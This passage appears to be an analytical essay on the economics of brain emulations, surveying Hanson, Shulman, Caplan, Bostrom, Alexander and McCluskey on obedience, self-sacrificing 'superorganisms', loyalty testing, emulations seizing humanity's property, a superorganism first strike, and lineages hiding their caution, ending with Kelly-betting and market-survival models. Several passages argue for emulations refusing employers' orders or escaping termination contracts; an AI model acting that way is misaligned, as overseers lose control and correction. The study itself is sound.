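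Human owners might also find it hard to supervise workers who think much faster than they do. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, calculated that if an owner checked once a day, ordinary emulations would experience three or four years between inspections. He compared them to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. He doubted that a firm under close human control could compete with one that gave its managers more discretion. Owners could delegate supervision to emulations, but then they would have to trust those emulations.

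Some of the disagreement is about how submissive emulations would be. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson allows that they might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people are now, but he doesn't expect extreme submission. He notes that workers in rich countries already accept more explicit ranking than most foragers and farmers would have tolerated. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander expects owners to drug emulations until they think only about their tasks. Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em* that breaks make people more productive, and that a wandering mind helps them find hidden problems and opportunities. If he is right, competition would preserve some of the attention that caution requires, though an emulation that noticed and reported a danger could still go on to do as it was told.

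### How accepting deletion could raise output

The emulations Shulman describes would comply without having to fear an owner. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. The abstract of his January 2010 Oxford talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, compares such groups to social insects and multicellular life. He expects the members' willingness to die to bring several economic advantages.

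**Copies at their peak.** People's output varies greatly with tiredness, distraction and boredom, and they produce nothing while asleep. An emulation's operators could save its state regularly, find when it worked best, and make every spur from that saved state, deleting each one when its task was done. For a longer job, they could let one copy learn the background, save its state again, and use copies of that state for the remaining parts. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. Part of the gain comes from skipping rest. Hanson explains in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that a copy that works for eight hours and then ends uses a third as much hardware per hour worked as one that also rests for sixteen.

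**Experiments in training.** Peak-state copying raises a lineage's output once, but better training could keep raising it. Operators could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them all, make the best performer the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that peak-state copying triples output and each round of experiments adds another 5%. After 23 rounds, the experiments would have more than tripled output again. Some methods might work only on the mind they were developed on, so rivals could not borrow them. Operators could also alter the software to imitate drugs or brain surgery. Shulman expects most such trials to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, and he fears that competition would push lineages into adopting risky changes.

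Deletion may be less essential to these experiments than Shulman suggests. The io9 interview mentions that a copy could retire to a slow life of leisure, and that hardware costs fall in proportion to speed. At that rate, a million failed trainees running at a thousandth of working speed would need about as much hardware as a thousand workers. A lineage that retired its failures would pay more than one that deleted them, but the difference might be small enough for the lineage to survive. Slowing the copies down would save less if storing a mind were expensive at any speed.

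Every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same motives, so one thorough investigation of its loyalty covers them all. Shulman suggests psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. The copies would agree to be deleted after a limited time, before experience could change their values. An employer or government could then trust a very large workforce without knowing each member, and the copies could cooperate where no law compelled them to.

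**Control over improved minds.** Whoever develops a better-trained emulation has to recover the cost of the experiments. If the new emulation copies itself as much as it can, wages in its trade quickly fall to subsistence and the developer earns little. Patents might help, but businesses would be strongly tempted to make pirate copies because labour would be such a large part of their costs. Members of a superorganism could decline to make extra copies. Because they would do so for profit, their restraint gives no reason to expect them to avoid a profitable step that might be wrong.

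Competition would let superorganisms turn these gains into a larger share of the population. Suppose that a self-concerned emulation produces $100 a day on a unit of hardware and a member of a superorganism produces $110 (invented numbers). The superorganism keeps adding members, bidding up the rent on hardware until it approaches $110. Self-concerned emulations that live on their wages then lose nearly $10 a day and soon can't afford to keep running. Shulman limits the claim to unregulated markets and to emulations that depend on wages. Those with land or investments could last longer.

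The first members would not need to be fanatics. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. He acknowledges that only one copy survives in this case, so the answers don't directly show how people would view dying for a sibling copy. Other people might regard deletion as death and still accept it for a cause, as a soldier does.

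Even an emulation that cared only about its own descendants would have reason to make them loyal to one another. If A creates B and C and cares equally about both, A gets more of what it wants when B and C care about each other equally. A group could therefore become more self-sacrificing over time even if its first members weren't unusually selfless.

### The war that only one side could accept

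Willingness to die could also change which wars are worth starting. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could completely destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. In a society of self-concerned individuals, each would face a 90% chance of death, a disaster by their own standards. A superorganism could treat the same loss like routine deletion, because it would rebuild its numbers on new hardware.

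A population that loses 90% of its members has to grow tenfold to recover, which takes a little over three doublings. If hardware doubled every month, as Hanson assumes in his book, and enough factories survived, the attacker would regain its original size in under four months. It would then have no rival. The threat of retaliation that had kept the peace would no longer deter it. The self-concerned power might anticipate this and be tempted to strike first, even though it would hate the losses.

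The contrast is less sharp if self-concerned emulations have backups. An emulation that believes restoring yesterday's copy restores the person would lose only a day, provided the archive survived. The example is strongest when the self-concerned emulations are very reluctant to be copied.

Shulman also fixes the losses at 90%, but a real attacker could not be so sure. Retaliation might kill everybody and destroy the archives too. An emulation with the roughly logarithmic values that Hanson expects would refuse a gamble with a real chance of leaving nothing, so a prudent superorganism might keep the peace out of concern for itself. Prudence would no longer hold it back if it became confident that enough copies would survive. A superorganism with option-preserving restraint would also object because destroying a civilisation cannot be undone, even if the attacker recovers completely.

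### Hanson's reply to Shulman

Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, agrees that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but disputes how much of it requires shared values. Among living things and human organisations, he sees strong loyalty at small scales and much less at large ones. A person's brain has more unified aims than a family, and a firm more than a nation. Even creatures with identical values can coordinate badly if they lack information or disagree about what to do.

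He thinks Shulman's argument treats values as a small file that a large mind could store in all its parts using little space. In a real mind, values may be mixed up with skills and habits. As different parts of an organisation adapt to local conditions, their values may change along with everything else. Finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work.

Working from one saved version would also limit what a lineage learns. If one copy spends years with a client and another designs bridges, there may be no way to combine the useful habits they acquire in a single mind. A superorganism that always returned to the same template would lose those habits. The emulation with the best average performance across many tasks may be worse at each task than a specialist. Shulman's method allows for new templates, so the problem is less serious for routine work than for jobs in which people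 keep learning.

Hanson raises a similar doubt about stronger loyalty. Genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped human minds to work in loyal teams. Making them even more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

Hanson's main alternative is a contract. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to live. Farmers have long faced something similar, since those who could not grow enough food starved. Hanson expects some selection for people who accept such terms peacefully, but thinks it would be much weaker than the selection needed for devotion to a superorganism. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules between copies of one person would add little cost.

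A copy that had agreed to be ended after a short task might change its mind as the time approached. Shulman expects self-concerned emulations to try to escape, and anyone relying on contracts would face that risk every time a task finished. But whoever runs the hardware could end the program, so contracts might be easy to enforce on copies that had no access to other computers. Contracts seem adequate for routine tasks in secure surroundings. Loyalty would be more valuable for work outside them, such as policing, espionage or war.

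Hanson accepts part of Shulman's picture. He expects all the workers in some jobs to be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and thinks this would help them coordinate somewhat better, but he sees no reason for it to spread to whole civilisations. Both sides rely on economic reasoning and comparisons with firms, farmers and insects, which cannot show how large a superorganism would become. Both expect reluctance to be copied to become less common, because a person who regards every deletion as murder would refuse both the contract Hanson describes and the cause Shulman describes.

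### Deference and restraint

Caplan's ideal worker is "humble", and so is a person who avoids irreversible steps for fear of being wrong, but the two may respond differently to a reckless order. This is an inference, since neither Caplan nor Shulman considers how compliant workers would respond to one. A deferential emulation would leave the decision to somebody else, while one that avoids irreversible steps would act on its own doubts even if its employer had none.

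| Order | Deferential emulation | Emulation with option-preserving restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Do a task that anyone can easily undo | Does it | Does it |
| Wait while others study a hard question | Waits | Waits, unless delay would itself close off an option |
| Take an irreversible step that may be wrong | Does it | Refuses, or asks for more time |
| Destroy the archives that would let others reverse a decision | Does it | Refuses |

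An obedient emulation and a cautious one would behave almost identically under a careful employer. A firm could watch its emulations be modest and patient for years without learning what they would do under a reckless manager. Staged tests could reveal the difference, but the ones Shulman describes measure loyalty. An employer who used them to choose workers would copy those who carried out an irreversible step and drop those who asked for time.

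Obedience also removes a check on whoever gives the orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous project needs ten workers and each has a 20% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten comply is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Ten fully obedient workers would always comply. Copying weakens the check even without selection for obedience. Ten fresh copies of one person, given the same order in the same circumstances, would probably decide alike, so the chance that all ten comply would be close to 80%.

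Caplan, in *Hanson's Predictions*, expects emulations to identify with their owners' interests and sees little role for disagreement or self-organisation among them. If so, doubters would have nobody to join. A reader of *Shulman On Superorgs* made the related point that members of a superorganism could differ in most of their values as long as they put the orders of a particular hierarchy above their own lives. Such a group might contain many cautious people whose caution did not affect what it did.

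There is a serious argument for obedience. Caplan thinks that robot-like emulations would leave humans in charge of politics and business, while human-like ones would probably do terrible things to the first humans who met them. In an earlier post, Caplan supposes that each generation of emulations has only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property. Emulations might live through about a hundred generations in one calendar year, so if the risk stayed the same in every generation, the chance over that year would be around 40%. Obedient emulations would at least let humans take their time, if humans wanted to.

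That benefit depends on cautious owners and carries a moral risk that Caplan largely sets aside. He doubts that emulations would be conscious, so to him a world of docile slaves that keeps humans rich and safe is a great outcome. Someone less sure would have to consider that the owners might be tormenting billions of people. Owners could free the emulations later, but they could not undo any suffering they had already caused.

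### Copies loyal to a cautious founder

Loyalty could protect caution if the founder of a lineage was cautious. Shulman points out that copies with stable, matching values could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or create an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism". He does not apply the point to temperament, but the same method should work for a founder who wanted to avoid irreversible steps. Billions of copies might keep that aim exactly, and more reliably than human heirs keep the wishes of the dead. Several such lineages might supervise one another through the joint monitoring teams that Shulman proposes.

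The founder would need an unusual mixture of moral caution and willingness to end copies in enormous numbers, which the lineage would have to do to compete with other superorganisms. A person who is unsure about hard moral questions may well be unsure whether ending a copy is killing. The lineage could compromise by pausing and storing copies instead of erasing them. This would free their processors for other work, and later generations could restart the copies if they decided that deletion was wrong. But the lineage would have to pay for storage that its less scrupulous rivals would not need.

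Perfect preservation could also defeat the founder's purpose. Waiting is useful only if the lineage can act on an answer when one arrives. Copies that keep returning to a saved state to prevent drift would keep the founder's doubts long after someone had resolved them. The lineage could pass on written records of what it learned, or let a few members deliberate for longer and then update the template. Each update could change the founder's values, so the lineage would have to accept some risk of becoming less cautious in order to benefit from waiting.

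Shulman thinks humanity might do best by shaping the first emulations to be benevolent, through careful selection, testing and cultivation. A scanning project that also wanted restraint would have to look for people who refuse some orders. Employers could read the same test results, and many would have a financial reason to copy the candidates who never refused.

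## Bostrom's case that competition removes whatever does not pay

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom argues that a world of freely copying minds could lose anything people value for its own sake, such as consciousness or enjoyment, if keeping it made a mind slightly less competitive. He does not discuss caution, so his argument applies to cautious minds only if caution also makes a mind less competitive.

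Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, which holds that people can trust evolution to keep moving in a good direction because it has produced minds, language and science from very simple beginnings. He replies that past progress may have been luck. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, thinkers on the remaining planets would still look back on a long record of success. Even if past progress was almost inevitable, the conditions behind it could change.

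### Why copying would put human values at risk

Bostrom says that human nature is in an evolutionary disequilibrium, because our desires evolved under older conditions and do not maximise our descendants today. For example, a man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but hardly anyone does. Like Hanson, Bostrom thinks selection would adapt our desires to current conditions if those conditions lasted long enough, perhaps by giving people a direct wish for offspring or a strong aversion to birth control. He cites research in which Roman Catholic women had about 20% higher reproductive fitness than women of other religions. This suggests that attitudes affect family size, though it doesn't show how reliably children inherit those attitudes.

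Copying would also remove the biological limits on population growth. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days or less. At one doubling a week, it would be about 4.5 quadrillion times larger after a year.

Bostrom, citing Hanson's 1994 essay for the economics, expects free copying to drive incomes down to near subsistence because the population could grow faster than any economy. Even a civilisation that spread through space at the speed of light would not gain resources fast enough to keep up. A welfare programme that guaranteed every new upload a minimum income would quickly go bankrupt.

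Hanson expects emulations in that position to give up "frills". Bostrom's two scenarios suggest how much might count as a frill.

### Minds that hand over their functions

Bostrom calls his first scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers". Researchers learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, which he calls modules, such as the one that does arithmetic, and to connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, which encourages further standardisation. Uploads then begin to buy abilities they used to have, renting arithmetic when they do their accounts and hiring a language module when they need to write. Eventually they hire executive modules, which scan a client's goals and manage the client's life accordingly.

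Some uploads would prefer to do these things themselves. Bostrom compares them to hobbyists who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans, and expects more efficient uploads to outcompete them over time. The result could be a very advanced economy in which nobody is conscious and so nobody benefits. Bostrom would not object to machines replacing biological humans if the machines were conscious and their welfare mattered.

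The scenario depends on how easily minds can be split into interchangeable modules. An arithmetic module might work only with a particular language module, and both might need a particular executive module. Outsourcing would then be almost unworkable, and whole minds like ours would remain competitive. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no good reason to be confident of it. Human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons.

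Executive modules would be the most dangerous purchase for a cautious upload, although Bostrom does not draw this conclusion. A module that pursues its client's goals efficiently suits an upload that knows what it wants. An upload with option-preserving restraint is unsure what it ought to want, so it needs a module that treats this doubt as a reason to wait. Such a module would turn down deals that a rival would accept. Uploads that chose modules by their financial results would gradually stop buying the cautious kind, and might become less careful without ever deciding to.

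### Work without enjoyment

In Bostrom's second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", minds stay conscious but lose the activities that make life worthwhile, such as humour, love, art, sport, friendship and philosophy. He suggests that the fittest way of life might be endless repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Of the lost activities, philosophy is the closest to caution, because people who want to postpone an irreversible step usually want time to think about it.

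One objection is that evolution produced these activities, since our Pleistocene ancestors already did many things with no obvious practical use. Bostrom argues that much of this behaviour works like a peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can grow. Such wasteful display signals strength or wealth in a way that is hard to fake.

He doubts that this would protect the same activities among uploads. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads would not need mates to reproduce. They could also hire auditors to inspect their minds directly, much as lenders today trust bank statements more than designer suits. Extravagant displays also need not be worth having. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, for example, rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of wealth.

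Restraint could also serve as a display of wealth, since a lineage that refuses profitable contracts shows that it has money to spare. But an auditor could certify that wealth more cheaply, and the lineage would then gain nothing from refusing contracts as a signal.

### What *Superintelligence* changed

Bostrom returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on multipolar outcomes, futures in which many agents compete and none is in overall control. *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2014), an excerpt from the chapter, is about the moods of emulated workers. Owners could adjust these moods with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, and would choose whichever was most profitable. Bostrom therefore thinks that emulations' living conditions would reveal little about how happy they are. In surveys, most people today describe themselves as fairly happy,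 but he points out that moods that suited hunter-gatherers might not suit emulations.

The best mood for work might be joyful eagerness, in which case the emulation economy could be a kind of paradise. It might also be "a sullen or anxious fixation" on finishing the job without mistakes. Bostrom claims only that we can't rule this out. Like the conscientious workers Hanson expects, the anxious worker might check every figure without asking whether the job was worth doing.

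Bostrom also places the loss of consciousness in the longer run, after the early emulation economy, when artificial intelligence replaces emulations or emulations have modified themselves so much that they are no longer like humans.

In 2004 he wrote that the hobbyists would lose out because they were less efficient, but in 2014 he also adds a condition, that resources flow, on balance, from less efficient participants to more efficient ones. An inefficient emulation that owns its hardware outright, and whose property is safe, might lose nothing.

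Bostrom also sees "great option value" in arranging matters so that somebody could step in if the emulation economy began to go badly. This applies the reasoning behind option-preserving restraint to a whole society. It gives people a reason to want some cautious decision-makers to keep their influence, although most of the chapter explains why competition might remove whatever does not pay.

### Surviving without influence

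Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they remain conscious and keep up activities worthwhile in themselves. He distinguishes two ways fitter rivals could outcompete them. The rivals might gradually take their resources until the eudaemonic agents went extinct. Or the eudaemonic agents might survive indefinitely, perhaps without falling in number, while their share of the population and its wealth kept shrinking.

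The second outcome resembles the earlier arithmetic, in which cautious emulations became a smaller share of the population without becoming fewer. If cautious lineages never expanded and rivals that started out equally numerous doubled every month, the cautious share could fall from half the population to less than 0.1% in ten months.

Bostrom doubts that such a minority could keep its property forever. Powerful rivals might seize it, or persuade governments to pass laws in their favour. In *Superintelligence 18*, a discussion by an online reading group on his book, one participant suggested letting each family of copies grow as much as it liked if it paid for its own members. Another replied that less efficient families would still have to defend themselves against more efficient ones, which could attack them through military force, hacking, propaganda or politics. Because defence costs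 money, a family that wants only to be left alone may still have to compete.

Even if the eudaemonic agents kept all they had, Bostrom would call the outcome a disaster, because their rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. A small community of musicians would still have its music, whatever happened elsewhere, but much of the point of option-preserving restraint is to keep choices open for everybody. A group of cautious minds with 0.1% of the wealth could look after its own archives and refuse to alter its own members, but it could do little to stop its rivals from closing off choices for everybody, for example by destroying something irreplaceable.

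A small group might do better if others needed it. Bostrom imagines a war over resources in which some alliances include both eudaemonic agents and others. With technology for scanning minds and controlling motives, agents might be able to commit to an alliance permanently and prove it. Some eudaemonic agents could then bargain for lasting protection by the winning side. A cautious mind would find this bargain harder to accept, because the commitment could not be reversed.

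### Giving up values in advance

Values that divert resources from growth could disappear before selection has time to act. Bostrom makes this point about rival powers, such as states. Suppose one power spends part of its income on eudaemonic activities while the others spend everything on growth. If the first power foresees that the others will overtake it, it may cut back on these activities immediately rather than after many rounds of competition.

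The same could happen to individual lineages, though Bostrom does not say so. In the earlier arithmetic, a bold type with a 10% copying advantage needed 49 rounds to grow from 1% to half of the population. Cautious lineages that did the same calculation might start accepting doubtful contracts in the first round. Nearly all of the population would still descend from cautious minds but would no longer act cautiously.

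This change could happen even if caution were not a real disadvantage. If most cautious lineages *believed* that caution loses, they would abandon it, and nobody would find out whether it might have helped them compete. Selection, by contrast, depends on actual results, so it would correct this mistake if enough lineages stayed cautious.

Some lineages might only hide their caution. Bostrom mentions eudaemonic agents that survive by keeping their inclinations "perpetually suppressed". A lineage that did this could act on its doubts again if competition eased, whereas one that edited them out might not want to. But while competition lasted, a lineage that hid its doubts would have to take the same irreversible steps as its rivals. A lineage that took its restraint seriously might also refuse to suppress it, because giving up restraint to survive would defeat the purpose.

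### The missing premise about caution

Bostrom claims that if consciousness or enjoyment reduces fitness, and nobody controls the competition, then over time the minds that have it will become extinct or marginal. He says there is no strong reason for or against assuming that unguided evolution would lead to either of his scenarios, and he recommends an agnostic attitude.

Bostrom's argument implies that competition would select against caution only if we add the premise that caution reduces fitness. This premise is hard to judge for option-preserving restraint, the kind of caution closest to Bostrom's concerns. Each refusal of a profitable step forgoes some profit, almost by definition, but a disposition to refuse can still increase profits overall, for example if clients trust lineages that sometimes refuse.

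The comparison with enjoyment is also imperfect. Owners might find that cheerful workers produce the most, which would give them a reason to preserve cheerfulness. Restraint is more vulnerable to competition than the things Bostrom writes about, because it can conflict directly with an owner's instructions.

### Scott Alexander's version

Scott Alexander, the blogger who predicted that owners would drug emulations, states the missing premise in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), a response to Bostrom's chapter. He argues that fierce competition, together with the power to edit minds, must remove everything that is not as productive as possible. He imagines that some agents will occasionally earn less than they could "because of some principle", and says selection will soon drive them to extinction.

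He offers this as an assertion for readers to challenge and does not defend it in detail. He also warns that the post ends in "total crackpottery", and its later parts describe microscopic economic agents that act almost entirely on reflex. The claim about principles therefore shows how Bostrom's argument would extend to restraint, but adds little evidence that restraint is a competitive disadvantage.

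Alexander's better-known essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes how competition can destroy something that all the competitors want to keep. *Notes From Moloch* quotes the essay's central principle, that once one competitor gains an advantage by sacrificing a shared value, the others must sacrifice it too or be replaced. Soon they are all equally competitive again, but they have lost the value they shared.

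Suppose two competing firms of emulations each spend one day in twenty considering whether their work is doing harm (an invented example). One firm stops and gains about 5% more working time. The other then has to stop too or fall behind, even though both might have preferred to keep the day. Neither firm ends up ahead, and nobody is checking for harm.

Alexander recognises that this process often stalls, because people may have resources to spare, reach physical limits on what they can sacrifice, or agree to hold back. He worries that technology weakens these protections. Cheap copying would weaken the first two, because it would leave most emulations with little to spare and let owners remove needs, such as sleep, that no human employer can remove.

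The writer Kaj Sotala offers a biological comparison in *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), which also discusses Bostrom's scenarios. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman placed viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some copies to a new dish. After 74 generations the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220, because shorter strands copied faster. The experiment shows how quickly selection can discard what has become useless. But the RNA only had to replicate, whereas emulations would have to earn a living by satisfying customers. They would keep whatever customers paid for, and the experiment doesn't show whether customers would pay for caution.

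In his 2016 *Book Review* of *The Age of Em*, Alexander describes how cautious workers might disappear. He suggests that an emulation that began to wonder about philosophy while drafting contracts would be given more of a simulated stimulant rather than fired. He adds that a boss who controlled a worker's reward centre could make the worker want nothing except the current task. Hanson replies that rest and wandering thoughts improve complex work, which is a reason to doubt that owners would go so far in every job. His reply is less reassuring about caution, since an owner could let a worker's mind wander and still edit out its objections.

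Alexander also argues that, even without editing any minds, an emulation economy could ignore the moral horror of 99% of people by copying the 1% who do not mind. One willing expert could be copied to fill every post, as with Hanson's contract lawyers. General reluctance would then protect people only if it led to a rule against the project, or if nobody with the necessary skills was willing.

He thinks this path could end in an "Ascended Economy", an idea he draws from the writer Nick Land. His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a search algorithm and its chief executive with business software. Automated banks replace its shareholders, and other automated firms replace its customers. Each change is profitable and removes somebody who might have objected to the next one, but at the end the company makes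 batteries only to help other companies grow.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish behaviour, and that decency would win if behaviour were only 95% selfish. In the example of the two firms, a little goodwill might well be enough to preserve the day of reflection. Goodwill would help less where copying decides who is in the population, because a more selfish type that makes copies faster can take over even when everyone else is generous.

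A participant in *Superintelligence 18* makes the related objection that sacrificing one value always serves another, and that ethical norms such as fairness exist partly to help people cooperate. They conclude that there is pressure in both directions and no guarantee which will prevail. Alexander's examples do not show which will. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Beren Millidge, who admires *Meditations on Moloch*, still describes worlds of many competing AI systems as "fairly underexplored".

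### Peter McCluskey's reply

Peter McCluskey, who had calculated how rarely human owners could inspect fast emulations, answered Bostrom and Alexander in 2017. He points out that their worry applies wherever no central authority can reliably enforce rules, not just among emulations, and that ordinary biological evolution could lead to the same result more slowly. He thinks the danger depends on how people would lose what they care about.

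If they would lose it in one identifiable step, he sees less reason for alarm, because people would know which step to refuse. If they took that step anyway, perhaps they had not cared very much. He compares them to people who worried that cameras would steal their souls until cameras became useful. This is a fair test of whether people sincerely value something when they can refuse without losing much, but a poor one near subsistence, where an emulation might abandon something it valued deeply because it would otherwise stop running.

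McCluskey finds gradual loss harder to deal with. Someone might give up a millionth of the traits they care about in exchange for twice as much of the rest, then repeat similar trades many times. He accepts that incentives would push people in a bad direction here, as in Bostrom's outsourcing scenario. Restraint could easily disappear this way. A lineage might make an exception for one urgent contract, then for a slightly less urgent one, without ever facing a clear choice between caution and profit.

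He is more hopeful about the time available to respond, because he expects most changes to an existing emulation to bring only small gains in efficiency. The fastest emulations would then have plenty of time to notice the altered ones spreading. Society might tolerate the altered emulations until they reached about 1% of the population and then suppress them, just as most laws aim to keep crime at a tolerable level. But observers would have to agree on what to protect and be able to measure it, which would be difficult for restraint because it can look just like obedience.

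McCluskey worries less than Bostrom about constant work, partly because he thinks designers could make minds that enjoy their work. He also expects the need for work to end. Once a civilisation has turned all nearby matter into efficient computers and sent out probes to settle the rest of the universe, it could devote its local resources to fun. He sees two main ways this could fail. The resources needed to store a capacity for fun, though tiny, might matter over very many rounds of copying, and hostile neighbours might force the civilisation to keep working for defence.

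If he is right, a civilisation can postpone enjoyment for a very long time and still have it later. Postponing restraint would not work the same way, because by the time emulations had converted every nearby planet and launched their probes, they would already have taken many of the steps a cautious mind would have wanted to delay.

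## The case that caution survives because it pays

Bostrom's argument applies to cautious minds only if caution makes a lineage less fit, and prudence may make it more fit. In the footnote predicting roughly logarithmic values, Hanson starts from the claim that evolution should favour values that are "roughly risk-neutral over the long term". An emulation with such preferences would value each extra unit of wealth equally until its lineage owned almost everything in the world, yet it would be careful with each bet along the way.

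### Why moderate stakes win

When a lineage reinvests its earnings, each round multiplies its wealth by some factor, so one large loss can undo several gains. If it gains 50% in one round and loses 50% in the next, it ends with 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its original wealth, although its average return was zero. Over many rounds, growth depends on the average logarithm of these factors, because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition.

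Suppose a lineage can make an even-money bet that it wins 60% of the time, and it stakes a fixed share *f* of its wealth in every round. Each win multiplies its wealth by (1 + *f*) and each loss by (1 − *f*). The average logarithm of the multiplier is 0.6 × log(1 + *f*) + 0.4 × log(1 − *f*). The table gives the results for a lineage that starts with 1 unit of wealth. "Typical" wealth assumes exactly 60 wins in 100 rounds, and "average" wealth is the mean over all possible sequences of wins and losses.

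| Share staked each round | Typical growth per round | Typical wealth after 100 rounds | Average wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.9% | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 20% | +2.0% | 7.5 | 50 |
| 40% | −0.2% | 0.8 | 2,200 |
| 50% | −3.3% | 0.03 | 13,800 |
| 100% | Ruin at the first loss | 0 | 83 million |

Typical growth is fastest at a stake of 20%, which is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, published the general method in 1956. Investors call it the Kelly rule: choose the stake with the highest average logarithm of returns. With typical luck, a lineage that staked 20% would take about 800 rounds to grow from 1% to 99% of the wealth against a timid rival that staked 5%, and about 170 rounds against a reckless rival that staked 50%.

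The averages in the last column come from a few very lucky runs. If a million separate lineages staked everything in every round, about 6,000 would remain after ten rounds, each with 1,024 times its original wealth. The group as a whole would be six times richer, so boldness would appear to be winning. After 27 rounds, about one lineage would remain, with 134 million times its original wealth and a 40% chance of losing it all in the next round.

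Hanson's condition about total world wealth rules out most of those prizes. If the world contained only 1,000 times a lineage's original wealth, a lineage that staked everything each round would need ten wins in a row to own it all, and the chance of that is 0.6%. A lineage that followed the Kelly rule would typically reach that total in about 340 rounds. Without such a limit, long-run risk neutrality would not lead to logarithmic values, because a lineage that wanted the highest average wealth would stake everything each time.

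The Kelly rule also assumes that the lineage knows the odds. If it follows the rule believing it will win 75% of the time when the true figure is 60%, it stakes half its wealth, which then shrinks by 3.3% a round. Betting too little does much less harm. Staking 10% instead of the correct 20% still gives three quarters of the best growth rate, while staking 40% turns growth into a slight loss. A lineage that is unsure of the odds therefore does better financially to bet low.

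### Risks that copies share

The Kelly rule limits how much of a lineage's wealth can depend on any one event. A lineage can follow it and still lose most of a hundred copies on independent ventures, as in the earlier example, because the whole group is never at risk. But copies have a lot in common, so some dangers would reach all of them.

Theft is one of these dangers. Hanson points out that pirates who stole one copy of an emulation could duplicate it millions of times and torture the duplicates into working, so he expects emulations to be somewhat paranoid about security. They might prefer physical bodies with skulls that self-destruct if broken into, and might refuse to travel as data without strong encryption. Copies also share a credit risk, because lenders might turn away an emulation if any copy in its lineage had deliberately defaulted. A careless or dishonest copy could then harm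 every other member, so a lineage that supervised its members would have an advantage.

Biologists have studied a similar problem under the name bet-hedging, in which an organism has fewer offspring on average but the number varies less between good and bad years. The usual example is desert annuals, plants that live for a single season. Only some of their seeds germinate in a given year, and the rest stay dormant in the soil. The biologist Dan Cohen published a mathematical model of this behaviour in 1966.

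Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all years are good and half are droughts. A seed that germinates leaves ten new seeds in a good year and none in a drought, while a dormant seed always survives. If all of a plant's seeds germinate, each leaves five seeds on average, but the first drought wipes out the line. If about 44% germinate each year, the number of seeds multiplies by 5 in a good year and by 0.56 in a drought. Over the long run it grows by about 67% a year, the most that any germination rate can achieve.

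A lineage could hedge in the same way by keeping idle copies in secure archives, though it would give up some growth in good years. The benefit depends on disasters striking all the working copies at once. If droughts affected only some fields and a plant scattered its seeds over many of them, dormancy would help it less. Dormant seeds in the plant model are also safe from drought. A disaster that destroyed every lineage and its archives would leave no careful survivors to multiply.

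### Which investors survive in markets

*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) describes an old argument from the Chicago School of economics that traders with accurate information grow richer until prices reflect their views. Whether this happens also depends on factors other than accuracy.

In a 1992 paper, the same two economists considered traders who all save the same share of their wealth. Those who follow the Kelly rule with correct beliefs eventually hold nearly all the wealth. A trader with correct beliefs but a different attitude to risk can lose to a trader with mistaken beliefs whose investments are closer to the Kelly rule.

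J. Bradford De Long and colleagues made a related argument in 1991. In their model, some traders underestimate risk, so they put more of their wealth into risky assets than accurate traders with the same temperament. If their trading does not affect prices, they can come to own most of the wealth. Their mistake helps them when the accurate traders are too timid to grow their wealth as fast as they could. If the people first scanned were more risk-averse than the Kelly rule recommends, selection might favour emulations that were bolder, or just more optimistic, than those people, but still not reckless.

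The results change when traders choose how much to save. *The Market Organism* models a market in which chance picks one of several states of the world each period, and traders can buy a security that pays out only if a particular state occurs. Suppose one state occurs 60% of the time. One trader believes this, another believes the figure is 50%, and both have logarithmic values and equal patience.

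Each trader divides its investments according to its beliefs. When the state occurs, the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to its rival's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. When it does not, the ratio is multiplied by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. These are the same factors as for the lineage that staked 20% of its wealth, so the accurate trader typically gains about 2% a round on its rival. Blume and Easley observe that wealth shifts between traders exactly as a statistician would shift probability between competing theories as evidence came in.

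They then give each trader a survival index, which is the logarithm of its discount factor minus a measure of the error in its beliefs. The discount factor is the weight a trader puts on the next period compared with this one, so a patient trader has a factor close to 1. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing. In the example, believing 50% when the truth is 60% lowers the index by 0.020. A mistaken trader with a discount factor of 0.98 has an index of about −0.040, and an accurate one with a factor of 0.95 has an index of about −0.051. The mistaken but more patient trader ends up with almost all the consumption, and the price settles at the wrong value.

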